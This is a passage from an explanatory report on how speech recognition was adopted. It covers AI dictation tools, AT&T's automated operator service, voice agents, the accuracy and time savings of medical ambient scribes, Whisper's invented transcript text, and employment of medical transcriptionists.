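Forecasters can test that explanation with a new group of dictation programs. Products such as Wispr Flow, Superwhisper and Aqua Voice, which attracted a keen following in 2025, pair a speech recogniser with a language model that tidies the transcript. The model removes "um"s and false starts, adds punctuation, and makes corrections the speaker says aloud, so that "let's meet Tuesday, no, Wednesday" becomes "let's meet Wednesday". A person who changes their mind a lot, as Kurzweil did, no longer has to delete the first version.

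This rewriting is aimed directly at the work of editing, but it also creates mistakes that are harder to catch. A misheard word in a raw transcript often looks odd, while a rewritten sentence reads smoothly even when its meaning is wrong, so the user has to remember what they said and compare. The underlying recognition also still makes errors, which Mansoor and colleagues measured at 3.9% to 13.6% for quiet English dictation. Someone who spoke at 100 words a minute and took ten seconds to fix each error would produce about 61 usable words a minute at the lowest error rate and 31 at the highest. At those speeds, only the better products clearly beat someone typing 40 words a minute, and none beats a fast typist, unless the user leaves some errors alone.

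Users increasingly leave recognition errors uncorrected because they are dictating to software that can often work out what they meant. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a style of programming he called "vibe coding", in which he spoke his instructions to an AI coding tool through Superwhisper and barely touched the keyboard. A coding assistant that receives "run pie test" will usually work out that the programmer means the testing program pytest. Because the speaker doesn't have to fix most errors, *r* in the formula falls close to zero for them, and dictation runs at nearly full speaking speed. A recogniser with a 10% error rate may therefore be good enough for instructing a coding assistant, though it would have been unsuitable for dictating a letter to a client.

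It is much less certain whether people in general now dictate more. The makers' figures describe customers who kept using the product, and those customers probably differ from everyone else. No one seems to have independently measured the share of text that people dictate. Dictation suits a programmer working alone with an AI agent, who has a private room, a reader that tolerates errors, and long, loosely worded instructions to give. Most office writing has fewer of these advantages.

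Language models also make it harder to judge Kurzweil's forecast that most text would be dictated. If someone speaks a two-sentence request and a model turns it into a 500-word email, they have dictated their whole contribution, but it is only about 5% as long as the email they send.

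## Automated telephone operators

AT&T, the American long-distance telephone company, began using a speech recogniser on its own lines in 1992. It only had to decide to do so, whereas dictation programs needed millions of people to change how they wrote. The recogniser had a vocabulary of five words, and by the end of the decade it was processing more than a billion spoken answers a year.

By then much of an operator's work was billing. Callers who wanted to charge a calling card or have someone else pay dialled 0 and the number, then told an operator what kind of call it was. At the end of 1978 about 60,000 operators did this work for the Bell System, the national network that AT&T ran until its break-up in 1984. They handled over 13 million toll calls on an average business day.

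### What happened on a call

AT&T researcher Wilpon (1994), in *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications*, describes a typical collect call, which the person answering pays for:

1. The caller dials 0 and a long-distance number, and a recording asks for the type of call: collect, calling card, person-to-person or billed to a third number.
2. The recogniser searches the answer for one of those four names, or for the word "operator".
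3. If it finds "collect", a recording asks for the caller's name, and the system stores the sound.
4. The system rings the other number, plays "You have a collect call from" and the stored name, and asks for a yes or a no.
5. On a yes it connects the two people. On a no it tells the caller that the other person refused.

No speech recogniser of the time could have identified the names of all AT&T's customers. The third step avoids this problem because the system only has to play the name back.

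The second step was harder than it looks, because people don't always answer with one word. In AT&T's early trials, about 20% of answers contained something besides the command, such as background noise or a whole sentence like "I want to make a collect call please". Most recognisers at the time were designed for answers containing only words from their list. Wilpon, Rabiner and colleagues added statistical models of other speech and background sound (*Automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech using hidden Markov models*, 1990). Their program looked for the sequence of models that best fitted the whole answer, for example other speech, then "collect", then other speech. It identified 99.3% of commands spoken alone and 95.1% of those spoken among other words.

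If one answer in five contains extra speech, those figures give an overall accuracy of about 98.5%. A collect call needs two correct answers, one from each person, which would happen about 97% of the time. In AT&T's field trials the system completed about 95% of suitable calls, close to the estimate from the laboratory figures.

A recogniser that always returns its best match will match even a cough to a command. It therefore needs a confidence score, a number showing how far to trust the match. One common method compares how well the sound fits the command with how well it fits models of other speech. The system rejects the match unless the command fits better by a margin that engineers choose. A strict margin sends some callers to an operator unnecessarily, which takes a little of the operator's time, but a loose one can lead the system to bill the wrong person or cut off a call.

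Lauren Weinstein, a telecommunications consultant, raised the second danger in the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators* (1992). Someone who answered "I don't know" might lose the call because the system had detected "no". "Know" and "no" sound identical, so a program that spots single words can tell them apart only by the surrounding speech.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology*, callers reached a live operator if they said "operator" or made a sound the computer could not interpret. The patent *Automation of telephone operator assistance calls* (1993) describes an arrangement that made such transfers easy. The machine occupies an ordinary operator's position, exchanges the same messages with the telephone switch as a human operator would, and passes on calls that its program does not cover.

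### Calls, savings and jobs

AT&T announced plans in March 1992 to replace 3,000 to 6,000 of its 18,000 operators by the end of 1994 and close 21 of its 31 operator offices. It does not seem to have published how many jobs the recogniser eliminated, as distinct from those lost to competition or a change in how people paid for calls.

The estimated savings rose over time. In 1994, Wilpon estimated them at well over $100 million a year. In Speech Technology's *Speech in Telecommunications*, an interview from 1998 or later, he put them at $200 million, and by 2000 AT&T was reporting over $300 million. These figures all come from AT&T, but they are believable. If the system did the work of 6,000 operators, $300 million comes to $50,000 per operator, which is reasonable for wages, benefits and office space.

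Wilpon expected the service to automate over a billion calls a year by the end of 1993. In 2000 it made 1.3 billion recognition attempts, and a collect call takes at least two, so it probably automated well under a billion calls that year.

In AT&T's trials, four out of five customers rated the system good or excellent. The Communications Workers of America, the main union for operators, thought the public would side with its members. Some operators began saying "Thank you for using AT&T and a live operator", and the union publicised cases in which operators had given first-aid instructions to parents of choking babies. AT&T replied that people in an emergency call 911 or the local operator.

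The callers had some reason to be impatient. Wilpon distinguished services that cut a company's costs from those that offer callers something new. Cost-cutting services mostly benefit the company, so callers have little sympathy when the machine fails.

The four dates are close together in this case. The benchmark result appeared in 1990. The service started in 1992 without a person checking each call, and AT&T planned to have it working nationwide by early 1994. Adoption was fast mostly because AT&T made the decision for its callers.

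### Why five words were enough

In the mid-1990s, the best research systems got more than a third of the words wrong in telephone conversations. By 2000, AT&T's service had a word error rate of 0.3%. Most of the difference came from the task. The table shows how quickly results worsened as the number of possible answers grew.

| Service | What the system had to tell apart | Result in the field |
|---|---|---|
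| Ameritech collect-call billing, from 1989 | Yes and no, with synonyms | About 95% of suitable calls automated |
| AT&T operator calls, early 1990s trials | 5 words | About 95% of suitable calls automated |
| NTT bank enquiries in Japan, from 1981 | 16 words | 96.5% of words right |
| Place names for directory enquiries, 1990s trials | 300 to 800 names | 72–80% right |
| Residential directory enquiries, 1990s trial | About 25 million listings | 45% of suitable calls automated |

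*The first three rows are from Wilpon. "Suitable" calls are those the designers expected the system to handle.*

The recogniser in the directory trial also showed the usual drop in accuracy from laboratory to field, from 92% of well-formed requests to 75%. Poza, de la Torre and colleagues (1991), in *An approach to automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech*, found a similar drop on a Spanish telephone news service, mainly because callers spoke in sentences when the recording had asked for single words.

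AT&T could also tolerate failures, because asking a caller to repeat one word takes a few seconds, much less time than finding and fixing an error in a dictated letter. Suppose the system rejects 10% of answers and gets half of those right on a second try. Only 5% of calls then need an operator, and the company saves 95% of the labour. At a 60% success rate, the savings would be smaller but might still exceed the cost of the system. The savings fall gradually as the error rate rises, as long as the system recognises its own failures and an operator is free to take over.

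Long numbers required greater accuracy per digit. In *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications*, Rabiner warned against building a service for spoken credit card numbers before the error rate fell below 0.5% per digit. Even at 0.5%, about 8% of sixteen-digit numbers would contain a mistake. AT&T's credit card business began accepting spoken account numbers in 1994. The recogniser got over 97% of whole numbers right, which implies an error rate below 0.2% per digit. Checking each result against the list of real accounts caught nearly all the errors.

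George Doddington, a speech researcher, argued in 1980 that simple telephone enquiries did not require a machine with full human understanding. Wilpon thought Pierce's 1969 letter had missed this point. NTT, the Japanese telephone company, was the first to prove it at scale, with a banking line that opened in 1981 and eventually processed over 360 million calls a year. Only about a quarter of its customers used speech, and they had few alternatives, since over 80% of Japanese telephones in 1981 had a rotary dial and could not send the tones that other automated lines relied on.

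### Stock quotes, flight times and open questions

By 2000 companies were running services with much larger vocabularies. The stockbroker Charles Schwab's quotation line took over 50,000 calls a day, and its rival Fidelity had a system designed for 250,000. Speech had an advantage because nobody can pick one of several thousand company names from a keypad menu. Most of these services tightly controlled the conversation. American Airlines' flight information line asked for the flight number, then the date, and callers had to wait for a beep before answering.

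AT&T's researchers wanted to let callers speak freely, so their system, "How May I Help You?", opened with that question and accepted any answer. In *A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing*, Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues used 10,000 recorded answers that callers had given to human agents who asked the same question. The answers averaged 19 words, and the best version of the recogniser got only 52.7% of the words right.

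This was less of a handicap than it sounds, because the system only had to sort each call into one of 14 types, or "other". It learned from the recordings which phrases went with which type. A caller who says "wrong number" almost certainly wants a refund, whatever else the caller says. If no phrase pointed strongly enough to one type, the call went to a person. At the setting where Riccardi and colleagues compared their methods, the system sent a person 40% of the calls it could have handled.

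The company then tried the system on more than 20,000 live customers in 1997. With a keypad menu, 40% of callers had abandoned the menu for an operator and 84% of the rest had reached the right place, so the menu had worked for about half of all callers. With the open question, about 10% of callers went to an operator unnecessarily and about 90% reached the right place. The overall success rate was about 90% if that last figure covers all callers, or about 81% if it excludes those who went to an operator unnecessarily. The system was a big improvement on the keypad menu, even though its recogniser had missed nearly half the words in laboratory tests.

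In the *Speech Technology* interview, Wilpon expected to see the open question in AT&T's network within three to five years. AT&T introduced it in customer service in the early 2000s, so the forecast was about right. His published predictions from 1994, the last of which was that at least one of the others would be wrong, had mixed results. He expected services with large but highly structured vocabularies before 2000, and the stockbrokers' lines fulfilled that. He expected unrestricted language understanding to take several decades to reach the mass market, which also looks right now. But he thought that by 2000 more people would get information remotely by voice than by pressing keys, and even in 2012 only a minority of call centres with automated menus accepted speech.

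### Nuance, SpeechWorks and the complaints

Two young American companies, Nuance and SpeechWorks, supplied many of these lines. Investors valued them as if speech would soon take over the telephone. According to Moore's timeline, Nuance's shares were once worth $160 and SpeechWorks' $100. In July 2002 both were at about $4, and Nuance then laid off 23% of its staff. ScanSoft, which already owned Dragon, agreed to buy SpeechWorks for about $115 million in 2003 and Nuance for about $221 million in 2005. Shares in the British supplier Vocalis peaked above £10 in February 2000, and in August 2003 its speech business was on sale for £1.

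The services kept working through the crash. The crash is weak evidence about whether recognition was good enough, because telephone companies and dot-coms had stopped buying equipment and share prices had been absurdly high. Analysts kept forecasting rapid growth, but they defined the market differently. The Kelsey Group estimated revenue from core speech technologies at $505 million in 2001, rising to over $2 billion in 2006. Frost & Sullivan put the voice recognition market at $107 million in 2002, rising to $1.24 billion in 2009. Definitions varied so much that either firm could later find one that made its forecast look reasonable.

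Callers became less patient as the systems spread. In February 2004 Richard Codey, the president of the New Jersey Senate, complained that using speech recognisers for directory assistance and other operator calls was "a troubling development" and broke the spirit of the state's service standards. The following year Paul English, a software entrepreneur, published a list of ways to get past companies' automated menus and reach a person. The list became popular and grew into a website, GetHuman.

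### Booking a flight by voice

One of the original statements in Moore's surveys was that automatic airline reservation by voice over the telephone would be the norm.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Years ahead of the survey | 10 | 7 | 13 | 17 | 9 |
| "Never" | 5% | 14% | 37% | 41% | 5% |

*Figures from Moore and Marxer.*

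The 2015 median of 2032 hides a split in opinion. Two in five respondents answered "never". If those answers count as later than any date, about 85% of the respondents who gave a date expected the event by 2032. The 5% in 2021 was a single respondent.

Recognition was not the main obstacle. Amtrak, the American passenger railway, introduced a spoken booking line in September 2001. Connections Magazine's *Hearing is Believing* reports that the line raised self-service telephone bookings by 71%. The magazine gives no starting figure, but the line evidently sold tickets when the best systems still performed badly on ordinary conversation.

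Travellers went to websites instead. According to Southwest Airlines' annual reports, its website brought in about 30% of passenger revenue in 2000, over half in 2003 and about 70% in 2006. In late 2003 Southwest announced that it would close three of its telephone reservation centres. A web page can show thirty flights and their prices at once, while a voice has to read them out one at a time. The website also removed the airline's labour cost, which was the reason for automating the telephone. By 2007, the year the 1997 respondents had picked, most of the remaining callers had problems the website could not solve, and those calls are the hardest to automate.

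So a forecast can get the technology roughly right and still fail because something else meets the need first. The respondents were asked about speech, and speech researchers had no particular reason to know what airlines were doing with web pages. Something similar happened with voice dialling, which let customers call someone by saying a name. In 1993 the telephone company NYNEX expected over 10% of its customers to sign up for such a service. These services recognised over 95% of names correctly but sold poorly, partly because each worked only from certain phones. Mobile phones with contact lists later removed most of the need for them, and also for collect calls, which had been AT&T's great success.

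### Voice agents built on language models

Since about 2024, companies have been adding agents built on large language models to their telephone lines. Typically a recogniser turns the caller's words into text, the model generates a reply, consulting company databases if needed, and a synthetic voice speaks it. Some newer products use one model that works directly with sound. Companies do not have to list the types of call in advance. An agent can ask a follow-up question, find an order, move an appointment, or pass the call to a person with a summary.

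Sellers usually advertise the containment rate, the share of calls that end without an employee joining. A caller who hangs up in frustration counts as contained. If 100 people call, 30 reach a person, 15 give up and 55 get what they wanted, the containment rate is 70% and the task success rate is 55%. There are few independent measurements of either rate on customer service calls.

One of the better public measurements of AI voice agents is a recruitment experiment that the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported in 2025. A recruitment firm assigned 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines, to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. About 5% of the people interviewed by the agent ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical trouble in about 7% of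 interviews. If the two groups don't overlap, roughly one interview in eight failed, compared with one in twenty suitable calls in AT&T's trials. This is a good result, because an interview is much longer and less predictable than a collect call. Professional recruiters had expected the AI interviews to lead to worse hiring, but applicants who had them were 12% more likely to get a job offer. However, job applicants may put up with more from an AI agent than customers seeking a refund would.

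Human intervention seems to be more common in customer service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, leaving a third for people. The chats were typed, so the assistant didn't have to recognize speech. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people for customer service again.

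Voice agents also have trouble with names and numbers, as earlier systems did. Li and Ray found this in calls to an AI banking agent. Checking what the caller says against a list of real accounts still helps, as it did in 1994, but a model that can generate any sentence can make mistakes that a system limited to five words could not. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. It is much harder to calculate a confidence score for whether a fluent paragraph matches company policy than for which of five words a caller said.

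In July 2025, legislators returned to the subject with a US Senate bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require companies to tell callers when they are talking to an AI and to transfer them to a person on request.

That same month the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced its calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to keep up. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. The bot may well have answered 2,000 calls a week, but staff may still have to help those customers if they ring back.

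## Medical notes: from dictation to automatic scribes

AT&T needed a person only for the calls its recogniser could not handle, and the recogniser could usually detect those calls. Software that drafts medical notes is much worse at detecting its own failures, so someone has to read every note, and speech recognition has mainly changed who does so.

For decades, doctors dictated notes onto tape or over the telephone, medical transcriptionists typed them, and the doctors signed them. Hospitals then began using speech recognisers to draft the note from the dictation. Either a transcriptionist corrected the draft before the doctor signed it, or the doctor corrected it alone. Since about 2020, companies have also sold ambient scribes, which record the conversation between doctor and patient and write the note from it. The doctor is usually the only person who checks that note.

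An uncaught error in a signed note may do no harm, but the next doctor or nurse tends to treat the note as fact. In 2012 an Alabama jury awarded $140 million to the family of a woman who died after a transcription contractor typed 80 units of insulin instead of 8. Human typists can make fatal mistakes too, so the fair comparison for any software is with the notes that people produce.

### What each check caught

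*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health care organisations dictated in 2016. A commercial recogniser drafted each note, a transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording and counted the errors in all three versions. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note, and so affect the patient's care, a bill or a lawsuit.

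| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Share of errors that were clinically significant | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's draft | 7.4 | 5.7% | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 8.9% | 14.7% |
| After the doctor's signature | 0.3 | 6.4% | 7.8% |

*Figures from Zhou and colleagues.*

The average draft had 38 errors in about 500 words. In one, "The patient disagreed with this recommendation" became "The patient did agree with this recommendation". In another, the transplant drug Rapamune became verapamil, which treats high blood pressure.

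Transcriptionists did most of the correcting, but they were worse at catching clinically significant errors than other errors. After their edits, the notes still had 41 clinically significant errors, 9% of the recogniser's 468, compared with about 5% for other errors. A likely reason is that serious errors often produce plausible sentences. "Initiated on layman will try therapy" is obviously wrong (the doctor had said "lamotrigine", an epilepsy drug), but "did agree" looks as plausible as "disagreed".

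The doctors' review was weaker. It cut total errors from 461 to 328, and clinically significant ones from 41 to 21. Half the doctors' signatures came more than 23 hours after the transcript, and one came 146 days after. Sixteen signed notes still contained the question marks that a transcriptionist leaves in place of an inaudible word, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. If doctors sometimes sign notes with visible gaps, they presumably also miss many unmarked errors.

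Some hospitals save the transcriptionist's wages by having doctors dictate straight into the patient's record and correct the text themselves. This shifts the work of correction to doctors, whose time is more expensive. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* collects controlled experiments in which dictating took 16% to 18% longer than typing. In one of them, an Australian experiment with emergency doctors cited by Zhou and colleagues, the dictated notes also had 4.3 times as many errors as the typed ones.

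In an earlier study, Zhou's group had found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes, about the same as in the dictated notes after a transcriptionist had edited them. This accuracy after editing was enough to sell the software for decades, even though nearly two-thirds of its unedited notes contained a clinically significant error.

### Recognising a conversation

A doctor dictating a note speaks into a microphone in practised phrases. A consultation is harder to transcribe because it is a conversation, and because the speakers turn away from the microphone during the physical examination. In 2019, *Challenges of developing a digital scribe to reduce clinical documentation burden* cited word error rates of 35% or more for commercial recognisers on simulated medical conversations recorded in nearly ideal conditions. A 2021 review, *The digital scribe in clinical practice*, found four studies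 of existing recognisers with rates between 38% and 65%. The best published system that researchers had built for medical conversations had a rate of 18%.

Ordinary products have now caught up with that system. For *Does Recording Hardware Matter for Clinical Speech Recognition?* (2026), Tran, Hu and colleagues re-enacted 35 primary care visits and recorded them on five devices at once, including a smartphone and a clip-on microphone. The six recognisers they tested had median error rates from 16.7% to 20.7%, and the choice of recogniser mattered more than the choice of microphone.

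Real visits are probably still harder to transcribe, because the people in this test were re-enacting conversations from transcripts. In the 1990s experiment that Lippmann described, error rates nearly halved when people read their own conversations aloud. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) reports a 45.2% error rate for 92 recordings of real primary care consultations, transcribed with WhisperX, a free tool based on OpenAI's Whisper model. The researchers thought this was probably too high, partly because their reference transcripts contained placeholders for names and notes about background sounds. The error rate of current commercial scribes in real visits could be anywhere between the test's results and 45.2%.

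A scribe can tolerate more wrong words than a dictation program because it doesn't have to reproduce the conversation. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes the usual steps. The software transcribes the recording, identifies the speakers, and passes the text to a language model, which writes the note under standard headings. A misheard "well" or "you know" is left out of the note. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* tested commercial products on simulated visits and found an average of 13.9 transcript errors per case, of which only 19.5% reached the note.

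Errors in names, numbers and negatives are the most dangerous to carry over into the note. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* lists mistakes that current products made when one person read surgical case reports aloud. "Hypothyroidism" became "hyperthyroidism", the opposite condition. "Nodal metastasis" became "no metastases", a creatinine level of 0.57 became 9.57, and "sleeve gastrectomy", an operation on the stomach, became "vasectomy". The language model that writes the note might detect the vasectomy error because it makes no sense in context, but it is unlikely to detect the thyroid error.

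An automatic scribe that confuses the speakers makes errors even if it transcribes every word correctly. A doctor who asks "Any chest pain?" may end up with a note that the patient reported chest pain.

### Minutes saved, and how often doctors used the scribe

Two randomised trials have tested ambient scribes in ordinary practice. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla or their usual methods for two months from November 2024. The other, at UW Health in Wisconsin, gave 66 clinicians access to a scribe from a randomly assigned week (1, 7 or 13) of a 24-week study, with those still waiting as the comparison group. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes the largest evaluation,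 a non-randomised comparison of more than 1,800 users at five American hospitals with 6,770 colleagues who had no scribe.

| Evaluation | Time writing notes | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | 9.5% less than the control group | Work exhaustion 0.23 lower on a scale of 0 to 4, possibly by chance |
| UCLA, DAX Copilot | 1.7% less, well within chance | Work exhaustion 0.32 lower on the same scale |
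| UW Health | 21 minutes a day less | Burnout 20% lower; 30 minutes less work outside working hours |
| Five hospitals | 16 minutes a day less (10%) | Half an extra visit a week; no clear change in after-hours work |

*The UW Health figures are from Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Podcast Episode Considers Impact of New Digital Technologies* (2026) and Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.*

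Automatic scribes do save doctors time, but not much. In the UCLA trial, according to HealthDay, writing time fell by about 41 seconds a note for doctors using Nabla and by 18 seconds for doctors without a scribe. Comparing only Nabla's users before and after would have given nearly twice the true effect.

There is reason to discount some of the more impressive results for AI scribes. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covered 263 clinicians in six health systems and reported that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, and employees of Abridge, which makes the scribe, were among the authors.

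Simulations exaggerate the benefit even more. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that a scribe cut documentation time by 69.1% in simulated primary care visits, about seven times the proportion saved at the five hospitals. Doctors in a simulation use the scribe as instructed, but in practice they mostly left it off.

At UCLA, doctors with DAX Copilot used it in 33.5% of their visits, and those with Nabla used it in 29.5%. If all of Nabla's time savings came from the visits where doctors used it, it saved about 78 seconds on each. At the five hospitals, only 32% of users turned the scribe on for more than half of their visits. These frequent users saved three times as much documentation time as users in general. Using the scribe more may have saved them more time, or the doctors it suited best may have used it most. Without random assignment,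 we can't separate these two explanations.

Most doctors who have an automatic scribe don't use it routinely. Comments in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* give some reasons. One doctor saved 15 minutes a day, while another found it "far less time-saving than I had anticipated". A third planned to keep using the scribe but said it could not produce a final note fit for billing.

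The fall in burnout is harder to explain than the saving in time. The researchers at the five hospitals doubted that such modest savings could fully account for the improvements in other studies. Doctors may prefer looking at the patient to looking at a screen, as several said. The results also come from surveys of people who knew they had been given a new tool, which may have made their answers more favorable. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review that pooled the studies, rated the evidence on time savings as low certainty, with a range that included no saving. Its estimates for burnout also included the possibility of no effect in a new setting.

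### Errors in the finished notes

Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies. Independent tests give more detail, though nearly all of them use simulated visits and notes that no doctor has corrected.

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration played recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in every case. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where the clinicians scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. The clinicians had no patient to look after, so they probably wrote better notes than a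 doctor running late would. The UW Health trial found no loss of note quality, presumably because doctors there had edited the drafts.

Ontario bought scribes without giving much weight to accuracy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 suppliers, using two simulated recordings. Twelve of the 20 products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Accuracy counted for 4% of the points and a presence in Ontario for 30%, so a supplier could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. The products also did not require doctors to confirm they had checked a note.

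The most detailed error count comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations, either simulated or written for the study, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and in two further reviews, AI models threw out any finding they could defensibly refute. After these reviews, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. The rate is 24.8% without invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to a patient's record might not have to guess.

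Some of the errors could have hurt someone. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, the note recorded an aspirin allergy, although aspirin can be an urgent treatment for chest pain. Another note listed half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call the doctor had said an examination was impossible, but the note contained a section describing the rash.

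One product worked from a written transcript instead of audio, so speech recognition could not have caused its mistakes. Even so, 21.3% of its notes contained an error, compared with about 40% for each of the other two products. The products differ in too many ways to say how much of this gap comes from speech recognition. But perfect recognition would evidently not make these notes reliable, and a forecaster who tracked only word error rates would miss this.

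The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the count is. When Fox and colleagues told the same AI reviewer to be lenient, it accepted 79.0% of the suspected errors in a sample, up from 9.3%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. Clinicians who checked small samples upheld 32 of 33 accepted errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected ones to be real errors. This suggests either that the published rate is too low or that people asked to check a flagged error tend to agree with the flag.

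Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by a scribe's maker that found unsupported statements in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. If that is right, faulty notes were about 50% more common with the scribe, a much smaller difference than "one note in three" implies.

The doctor's review determines how many of these errors reach a patient's record. In the 2018 dictation study, review before signing cut the share of notes with a clinically significant error by nearly half. If doctors did as well with scribes, the 31.3% would fall to roughly one note in six. Nobody has measured this properly, and the share could be lower for a doctor who reads the draft while the patient is still in the room.

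### Text that nobody spoke

Older recognisers made errors by choosing the wrong word for a sound. Many newer ones can also write whole sentences that nobody said. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, writes each word partly by predicting what should follow the words it has already written. When the recording contains little clear speech, as in a long pause, it may continue with plausible text.

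*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, measured how often Whisper invented text when transcribing 13,140 short clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people who have aphasia and with a comparison group. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to Healthcare Brew (2024), Whisper invented text in 187 of the ten-second clips, or 1.4%. Nearly 40% of the inventions were harmful or concerning, because they described violence, made up facts about people or implied a false authority. Whisper invented text more often for people with aphasia, who tend to pause for longer, than for the comparison group.

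The true rate was probably a little higher. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the method, the researchers ran Whisper more than once and read only the clips where the transcripts differed. They would have missed any invented sentence that appeared in every run.

A 15-minute consultation contains 90 ten-second clips, so if inventions occurred independently in 1.4% of clips, 72% of consultations would have at least one. This overstates the risk for most patients, because inventions cluster in particular recordings and the sample deliberately included people whose speech is hard to recognise. However, people with such speech are also more likely than most to be in a hospital.

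Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in an October Associated Press article, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, that hospitals were using tools based on Whisper anyway. One of these was Nabla, the scribe that later saved time in the UCLA trial. Nabla deleted the original recordings, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the note had no recording to check it against.

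#### Newer recognisers

Researchers have since tested recognisers on recordings with no speech, where the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 wrote something for 40.3% of such recordings, often a filler or a phrase typical of subtitles. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% for the same model on a different set. The rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of noise.

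More recent models do better but still fail often. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, invented text for 25.2% to 29.3% of a set of noise recordings. The researchers' own system, trained to recognise when a signal was too uncertain to transcribe, invented text for 4.5%. Aparin and colleagues cut Whisper's rate from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting its internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The problem looks fixable, though a method in a paper may take years to reach the products that hospitals buy.

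These tests are much harsher than a consultation, which is mostly speech. Many scribes also separate speech from silence before transcribing, which should remove most opportunities for this kind of error. But other recognisers may have picked up Whisper's tendency to make such errors, since *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained some of them, such as Distil-Whisper, on its transcripts. However, *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

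#### Why fluent errors are harder to catch

*Calm-Whisper* also argues that reviewers can usually recognise and filter out text that a model invents during real speech. That is believable when the invention is a violent remark or a subtitle credit in the middle of a consultation, but much less so when it is a physical examination written in the usual wording under the usual heading.

A doctor checking an automatic scribe's note has to compare it with memory or with the recording, as with dictation tools that rewrite a transcript. Few doctors have time to replay a visit, and after twenty patients they may not remember whether they asked this one about allergies. Omissions are hard to notice because they leave nothing on the page to question. They made up about three-quarters of the errors in the 2025 test of five scribe products on simulated visits, according to Fox and colleagues.

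Fox and colleagues expect doctors to overlook fabrications that read fluently, but they state that this is an inference and that they did not measure what doctors catch when signing notes. The 2018 dictation study indirectly supports the inference, because clinically significant errors survived transcriptionists' edits at a higher rate than other errors. Better language models will probably make fabrications harder to catch before they make them less common, because they remove the odd phrases that used to alert readers.

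### The jobs of medical transcriptionists

People who expected speech recognition to abolish medical transcription were too early, but US government forecasters made the opposite mistake. In the 2000s the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead, expected the number of medical transcriptionists to grow. It expected an ageing population to need more medical tests and treatment, and speech recognisers to make so many mistakes that somebody would have to edit their drafts.

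| Projection | Jobs at the start | Jobs projected | Jobs later counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2016 | 98,000 | 112,000 | Under 60,000 in 2016 |
| 2008 to 2018 | 105,200 | 116,900 | Under 60,000 in 2018 |
| 2024 to 2034 | 43,900 | 41,800 | 42,000 in 2025 |
| 2025 to 2035 | 42,000 | 40,200 | – |

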